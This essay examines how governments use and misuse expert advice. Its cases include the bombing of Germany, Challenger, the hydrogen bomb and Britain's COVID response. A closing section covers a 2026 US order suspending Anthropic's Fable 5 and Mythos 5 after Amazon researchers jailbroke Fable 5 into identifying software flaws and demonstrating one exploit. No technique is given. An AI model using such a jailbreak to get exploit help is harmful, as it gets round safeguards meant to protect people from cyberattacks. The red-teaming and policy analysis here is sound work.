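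Experts still differ in emphasis over what to do about serious risks while the evidence is coming in. A government can narrow that gap with an if-then rule, which sets out in advance what it will do if a certain test result appears. Sceptics can accept a strict response because they never expect to see the result, while worried experts can accept it because they expect to see it soon. But both sides still have to agree on which result triggers the response, which reopens the argument about how much proof is enough.

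### The argument for deference

If AI policy depends on evidence that few politicians can assess, perhaps they should simply do what the experts say. The argument for this has four premises:

1. AI experts know more about AI than elected officials do.
2. Officials can't check what the experts tell them.
3. People who can't check a claim should accept the judgement of those who know more.
4. Decisions about AI policy are mainly questions about AI.

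It would follow that officials should adopt the policies that AI experts recommend.

AI experts clearly know more about AI than non-experts do, but only on questions within their own specialty. Someone who trains models may know little about cyberattacks or safety research.

Officials usually can't check technical reasoning themselves, but they can use the indirect checks Goldman describes, such as looking at experts' track records and interests. These checks make officials less helpless, though they still depend on experts for much of what they believe.

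Deferring to people who know more is sensible when they broadly agree. Hinton and Yann LeCun both know far more about AI than any minister, but where they disagree, a minister cannot defer to both. Accepting experts' judgement about what is true also does not settle what a government should do, just as a patient can accept a surgeon's estimate of the odds and still refuse the operation.

The weakest claim is that AI policy is mainly about AI. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023), an essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes an American task force that studied whether to build a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report detailed how the resource would work but included only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. That problem, whether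 the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, is a question for economists.

Mittelsteadt thinks that computing costs are usually not much of a barrier. This is hard to reconcile with the UN panel's finding that only a handful of organisations can afford to train the most powerful models, though many useful AI products need far less computing power. But the criticism of the task force doesn't depend on who is right, because two paragraphs were too few to settle the matter. Mittelsteadt, who is also a computer scientist, proposes that governments add people who know about labour, law, health and education and stop reserving senior posts for technologists, but doesn't want them to have fewer technical experts.

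The philosopher Stephen Turner raised a more general worry in *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001). In a democracy, citizens are supposed to discuss public questions as equals, which they can't do if only a few understand the subject. The state is also supposed to be neutral between opinions, but it isn't when it pays for some people's opinions and treats them as knowledge. Turner still allows experts some authority. The public has in effect accepted the authority of physicists, because anyone can see that what they build works. Other experts have persuaded only the officials who rely on them, and the public has had no real chance to accept or reject their claims.

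On this view, AI engineers have earned considerable authority about what their models can do, since more than a billion people use them. That authority doesn't automatically extend to their views on licensing, employment or the chance of human extinction. They may be right about all three, but they have to make their case to the public as well as ministers.

### What an official may reject

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for scientists. They are easiest to tell apart in a single decision, such as whether to let companies release the weights of their most capable models for anyone to download and modify. A pure scientist publishes research on how easily people can remove a model's safeguards but takes no part in the decision. A science arbiter answers the minister's factual questions, such as whether a company can recall a model after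 release (it can't). An issue advocate argues for one policy, perhaps a ban. An honest broker sets out several policies, from free release to a ban, and explains what each would probably lead to.

Pielke accepts all four roles, but objects to advocates who present their preferred policy as if science required it. When people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, experts need only answer factual questions. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading. When people want different things, as they do over abortion, more facts won't produce agreement. Much of AI policy is more like the abortion debate, so a government usually needs a broker. Pielke thinks a committee can do that job better than one person.

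The UN panel has tried to be a broker and describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but this is hard to keep up. In a press release about the panel's report (United Nations, 2026), co-chair Maria Ressa says the risks of the present course are "too high". Scientists can estimate how high a risk is, but whether it is too high depends on what people would give up to reduce it. The report also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI companies. This may be good advice, but it is policy advice from a body that the UN created.

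The same fact about released weights can support opposite policies. The UN panel points out that a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. This makes misuse harder to stop. It also means a foreign company can't cut off a hospital that relies on the model, and the hospital can keep its patients' data on its own computers. A minister in a country with little computing power, whose main language the big companies neglect, might accept everything the experts say about misuse and still refuse to support a ban.

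An elected official may turn down experts' recommendation without rejecting their science. The official may give more weight to one outcome than the experts do, accept a risk that they would avoid, or decide that another problem is more urgent. The official may also demand more or less proof than the experts would, but should say which mistake seems worse. But the official isn't entitled to claim that companies can recall a released model, describe a divided panel as united, or report a 25% estimate as 1%.

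Forecasts are a harder case, because an official can have good reason to doubt one. The forecasters may have a poor record on similar questions, or no record at all. But a decision about the future always relies on some forecast, so an official who rejects the experts' figure should give another and explain where it came from. Otherwise the official has probably assumed that the danger is zero.

Officials can also hide their own choices behind experts. A minister who says the government is simply following the science makes it harder for voters to see that anyone made a choice. On the release of model weights, the minister could instead say: "The experts tell me criminals will misuse some of these models and that we won't be able to take them back. I'm allowing their release because our hospitals need systems that nobody abroad can switch off." Voters could then disagree with the minister's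 priorities without having to decide whether the experts were right.

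## Cases in which expert advice failed

A minister who understands expert advice and openly rejects it may be making a bad decision, but nothing has gone wrong with the advice. After a disaster, though, an open rejection can look much like a warning that never arrived or that nobody understood. Four questions, asked in order, help to tell these apart:

1. Did the government choose people who knew the subject, and did they have the evidence they needed?
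2. Did their advice reach someone with the power to act while the decision was still open?
3. Did that person understand what followed from the advice, what would change it and how sure the experts were?
4. If so, did that person knowingly decide against it?

The order matters because nobody can misunderstand a warning they never received, or knowingly overrule one they misunderstood. By this test, the Bay of Pigs estimate was a failure of understanding, and the Medicare breach was mainly a failure of hearing. A single decision can involve several failures, so an investigator should keep looking after finding the first. The investigator should also ask whether the decision would have been different if the faulty step had worked. Sometimes it would have been the same, which means the failure didn't cause the result.

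*Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) lists reasons why politicians ignore experts, most of which concern how governments choose, hear or understand them. Governments may choose experts from a single discipline, whose advice leaves out side effects that matter politically. Advice may come at a bad time or reach the wrong people, because scientists often don't know who prepares a decision. The explanation may be unintelligible. Politicians may also understand the advice but reject it because it would lose them votes or because the opposition has already adopted it.

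If the government chose good experts, heard them, understood them and followed their advice, and the result was still bad, then either the experts made a mistake or the cause was bad luck.

### Why a bad outcome doesn't prove bad advice

Suppose an adviser says that a project has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. The minister goes ahead and the accident happens. Before the accident, the minister was 80% sure that the adviser was reliable, and thought that an unreliable adviser might say 10% when the true chance was 50%. The minister's confidence in the adviser should now be:

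(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

The accident is a good reason to trust the adviser less, but there is still an almost 50% chance that the advice was sound. Without the accident, the minister's confidence would have risen only to 88%. A single result is weak evidence about an adviser who gives probabilities, so an investigator has to look at what people knew and said before the decision.

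### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing of Germany

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, was Winston Churchill's friend and main scientific adviser during the Second World War. Before the war, Lindemann had quarrelled with Henry Tizard while serving on Tizard's committee, which promoted radar for Britain's air defences. In *Science and Government* (1961), the novelist C. P. Snow used their rivalry to warn about leaders who listen to only one scientist.

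In March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short calculation about bombing German cities. He expected Britain to build 10,000 more heavy bombers by the middle of 1943, each of which would drop about 40 tons of bombs in its working life. He estimated that each ton dropped on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless. If half of the bombs, or 200,000 tons, fell on the built-up parts of Germany's 58 largest towns, 20 to 40 million people would lose their homes. About 22 million people lived in those towns, and he thought that losing their homes would break the German people's spirit.

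Tizard expected about 7,000 bombers and thought that only a quarter of the bombs would hit built-up areas. These two changes alone reduce the total to 70,000 tons, about a third of Lindemann's figure. According to Snow, Tizard judged Lindemann's estimate of destruction five times too high, the physicist Patrick Blackett judged it six times too high, and a postwar survey found it had been ten times too high. Lindemann's view prevailed anyway, largely because, Snow thought, no other scientist had comparable access to Churchill.

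Later historians have found much wrong with this story. The official history by Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, also published in 1961, shows that the Air Ministry had ordered the attack on German cities on 14 February, six weeks before Lindemann wrote. Tizard also told Lindemann that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, but doubted that bombing on the planned scale could be decisive. Ministers did seek another opinion on what bombing could achieve, but they asked a judge, John Singleton, rather than a scientist.

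Lindemann also cared about evidence. In 1941 he had his assistant examine photographs from bombing raids. The assistant found that when crews said they had attacked their target, only about one in three aircraft had come within five miles of it.

Lindemann's private access to Churchill sometimes worked very well. In June 1940 the young physicist R. V. Jones concluded that German bombers were navigating by radio beams. Tizard was sceptical, but Lindemann took the idea to Churchill, who called a meeting. Jones was right, and if Churchill had relied on Tizard alone, Britain might have lost time.

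Lindemann was a capable scientist, but Churchill had arranged things so that his friend's optimistic calculation came straight to him, while the objections went mainly to other people. A rival adviser with equal access to Churchill would have improved the advice. This probably would not have stopped the bombing, which had already begun, but it might have affected how many aircraft and crews the government committed.

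### The Challenger launch

In a conference call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold, and recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), as it had been for the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them sharply. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

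The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about the engineers' objections. Lower-level NASA managers had considered the matter closed and had not reported it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

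The discussion on the call before the Challenger launch was flawed because it focused on the flights with O-ring problems. The shuttle had flown 24 times, and O-rings in the booster joints had shown heat damage or leaks on seven of those flights. Temperature seemed to matter little among those seven, since one had taken place at 75°F. Problems were more common at low temperatures, but this is clear only when the undamaged flights are included.

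| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 65°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| Above 65°F | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Nobody on the call presented the data this way. The engineers were right about the danger but had a weak argument for it. The managers asked them to prove that launching was unsafe, when they should have asked Thiokol to prove that it was safe.

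In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that after years of flights with minor damage, both NASA and Thiokol had come to treat damage as normal. She rejects the idea that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. This makes the case more worrying, because a rule against recklessness would not have helped people who believed they were being careful.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from the earlier flights that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting for a temperature of 60°F would have cut that chance to about 2%. If the true chance was near 13%, Challenger was likely to survive the launch. Had it survived, the decision would have been just as bad, but there would have been no commission, and the managers might have concluded that the engineers worried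 too much.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members at the meeting advised against the programme.

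Their report separated the technical forecast from the recommendation. They gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". But they saw no limit to the weapon's power except the difficulty of delivering it, and thought using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, hoping to set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil "in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

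The commission itself split three to two against the bomb. Other physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, lobbied for it, and so did the military chiefs. President Truman asked three officials to advise him: Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the defence secretary; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Gordon Arneson, an aide to Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

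Truman had chosen eminent scientists, and their advice reached him and Acheson in time. Acheson clearly understood it, since he objected to its central argument that an example could persuade a hostile government to disarm. Truman's understanding is harder to judge from a seven-minute meeting, but he knew what the committee recommended and that Lilienthal agreed, so he overruled his advisers knowingly, as an elected president may.

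Historians still disagree about whether the United States should have held back from developing the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have waited without losing its lead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The committee's forecast held up, as the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. But whether restraint would have worked depended on Stalin, and physicists had no special expertise in predicting how he would respond.

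The secrecy around Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb deserves more criticism than the decision itself. Citizens learned of the decision only when he announced it, and could not have known that his scientific advisers had unanimously opposed a crash programme.

### British advice on COVID-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, on preparations before 2020, in July 2024. The government had planned mainly for influenza. The Inquiry found that ministers had not received a wide enough range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they did get. Advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, it found, and their advice suffered from groupthink. This was a failure in how the government chose experts, even though many of the individual scientists were excellent.

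The second report, in November 2025, judged the government's decisions during the pandemic. It called the response "too little, too late" and described February 2020 as a lost month. The Inquiry cited modelling that suggested England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if it had locked down on 16 March instead of 23 March. This estimate depends on what the model assumes people would have done without an order, since many had already begun to stay at home.

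The delay had more than one cause. On 13 March the government's main scientific committee, SAGE, recorded that its data were five to seven days old and that Britain probably had more cases than it had thought. If cases were doubling every three days, that lag would hide between two-thirds and four-fifths of them. A prime minister who had followed all of the committee's advice until that day would still have acted late. Politicians can hardly take all the blame, though the Inquiry found they had shown too little urgency over the preceding weeks.

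The Inquiry praised SAGE for producing high-quality advice very fast, but found that the government had made the advice less useful by not setting clear objectives. A committee can't say which measures are best without knowing whether ministers want to prevent as many infections as possible or only to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. Gottstein and Matz had argued years earlier that scientific advisers should generally not recommend a course of action until someone tells them the precise goal and the limits on how to pursue it.

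Political leaders also struggled to understand scientific advice. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in a diary that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was "bamboozled" by a discussion of models. Vallance told the Inquiry that other European leaders had similar trouble with exponential growth. Sometimes the government did not consult the scientists at all, as when the Treasury launched a scheme in August 2020 to subsidise restaurant meals.

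On 21 September SAGE put forward a list of measures that included a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker". The next day Johnson asked people to work from home if they could and made pubs close at 10pm, but he rejected the lockdown. England went into a second lockdown on 5 November. Rejecting the circuit breaker looks much more like a knowing decision to overrule the scientists than anything in March does. Johnson also had to consider jobs, schooling and public consent, which weren't SAGE's responsibility, but the Inquiry still criticised him for delaying.

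Whether Britain "followed the science" therefore depends on the month. Reforms aimed at the September failure, such as making ministers publish their reasons, would have done little about the old data in March.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two AI models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer networks. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get approval before making either model available to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the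 government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how it reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call they had scheduled about something else. The officials urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. By the next evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had issued the order, which President Trump had agreed to, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables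 new AI model after White House security directive*.

An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon's report may have reached officials less by accident than it appears. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials. The public accounts don't establish whether those companies had tested the model themselves or had only heard about Amazon's report. Their calls should have counted for much more if they had done their own testing.

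### What the finding showed

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the flaws were minor and already known, that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models, and that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

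| | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities | It was narrow and gave access to nothing that weaker models lacked |
| Notice | Officials spent hours asking the company to act | A call at 1pm gave it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| Cooperation | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection |
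| Remedy | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | No developer can prevent every jailbreak |

Some people on the two sides may have been arguing about different things. If officials feared what Fable 5 had produced for Amazon, Anthropic's tests are a strong answer, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. But officials may have feared that if one safeguard had failed, others would too, and that someone would soon reach the much greater abilities the safeguards were meant to block. An official told Axios that other models posed no such threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Tests of weaker models don't address that worry, but evidence that the technique failed on more dangerous requests would. Anthropic says that it did fail on them, and that thousands of hours of testing before release, including by the American and British governments, had found no method that removed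 the safeguards broadly.

The word "jailbreak" probably made this worse, because it covers both a trick that gets one harmless answer and a method that removes nearly every safeguard. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. With such a score, officials would at least have known which kind of jailbreak Amazon was reporting. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, all of which have an interest in how strict it is.

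According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible with current methods. If the accounts are right, the officials either hadn't heard this view or didn't believe it.

### Who assessed it

Amazon's researchers were competent to find the flaw. Amazon's warning is more credible because its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet, though it also sells its own AI models, which is a reason for some caution. But Jassy and Bessent are not security researchers, and the public record doesn't show which government specialist, if any, examined the report before Lutnick signed the order.

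The Commerce Department's own testing centre was the obvious source of expert advice. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The company doesn't say when they reached that view, or whether anyone consulted them on 12 June. The centre's own account would be better evidence than Anthropic's.

The White House also had few settled advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks had already moved to the president's science council, that another AI adviser was about to leave, and that Bessent had clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

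Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had helped with an international agreement on export controls, read the research and thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of others signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Their agreement is good evidence that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. It is weaker evidence that the order was unjustified, because Moussouris got the research from Anthropic and the signatories may not have known what the intelligence agencies knew.

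The agencies may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, though it was unclear how they had learned of this. Anthropic said that the White House never raised the matter with it. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model than officials had approved. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* takes this to mean that the order may have been ready in advance. If so, Amazon's finding resembles Lindemann's calculation, which arrived after the main decision. (Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 as well, according to DiMolfetta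 (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.)

Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, questioned whether security concerns were the real reason for this one.

### Why the government lifted the order

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days, but the first round of talks failed. The company then trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted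 the controls on both models.

Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the administration lifted the restrictions after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Lutnick said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Abdulla (2026), in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, connects the decision to the new safeguards and to Anthropic's work with federal agencies. These accounts don't show whether officials changed their minds about the danger or got the fix they had asked for, so lifting the order doesn't prove that imposing it was a mistake.

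How the advice failed, if it did, depends on what happened inside the government on 11 and 12 June. If nobody asked the testing centre, its experts went unheard while a company's chief executive reached officials in an afternoon. If the centre explained that the jailbreak was narrow but officials thought it was general, they misunderstood the advice. If they understood and acted anyway because of intelligence about China, they overruled the centre, perhaps with good reason. If the centre shared their alarm, the advice may not have failed. A dated note of who assessed the finding and what they concluded would settle most of these questions.

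The process is easier to criticise than the decision to suspend the model. Tucker and colleagues say the government imposed and reversed the 18-day suspension at its own discretion, without a process set out in law. Anthropic and Warner both want such a process, and Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". A rule requiring a written assessment by government testers within 48 hours would have kept Fable 5 online for about five and a half days instead of three and a half. If the danger was real, the two extra days might have been harmful. An emergency rule could let officials suspend a model at once, with the suspension expiring unless the testers confirm the danger.

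### Failures, signs and safeguards

Most safeguards against one kind of failure make another more likely, so a government should choose safeguards according to the failures it actually has. For example, a prime minister who already hears from too many advisers doesn't need another one.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser has no rival | Objections reach the leader only through that adviser | A second adviser with equal access | The leader picks whichever advice is convenient |
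| Advisers think alike | Nobody can name a point on which they disagree | Outside critics with access to the same evidence | Weak objections look as serious as strong ones |
| Advisers lack current data | Estimates don't state how old the figures are | Faster reporting, with the delay stated | Officials react to figures that later prove wrong |
| A warning stops below the top | Reports say a problem is closed but not who objected | A right to send dissent to the final decision-maker | Too many warnings for anyone to read |
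| A warning bypasses the government's own experts | Officials act within hours on a verbal account | A written check by in-house testers, with a deadline | A real danger continues during the check |
| Officials misunderstand the advice | People use the same word but expect different consequences | Numbers, defined terms and asking the official to restate the advice | False precision, and more time spent on each decision |
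| Ministers set no clear aim | Advisers guess what ministers will accept | Written objectives before the advice begins | Ministers stick to an aim after circumstances change |
| Ministers hide that they overruled the experts | They attribute a political choice to "the science" | Publishing the advice and the reasons for rejecting it | Advisers write less frankly, or reveal secrets |
| The government silences its own experts | Reports stop appearing | A legal duty to publish | Legislators cut the budget instead, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment |
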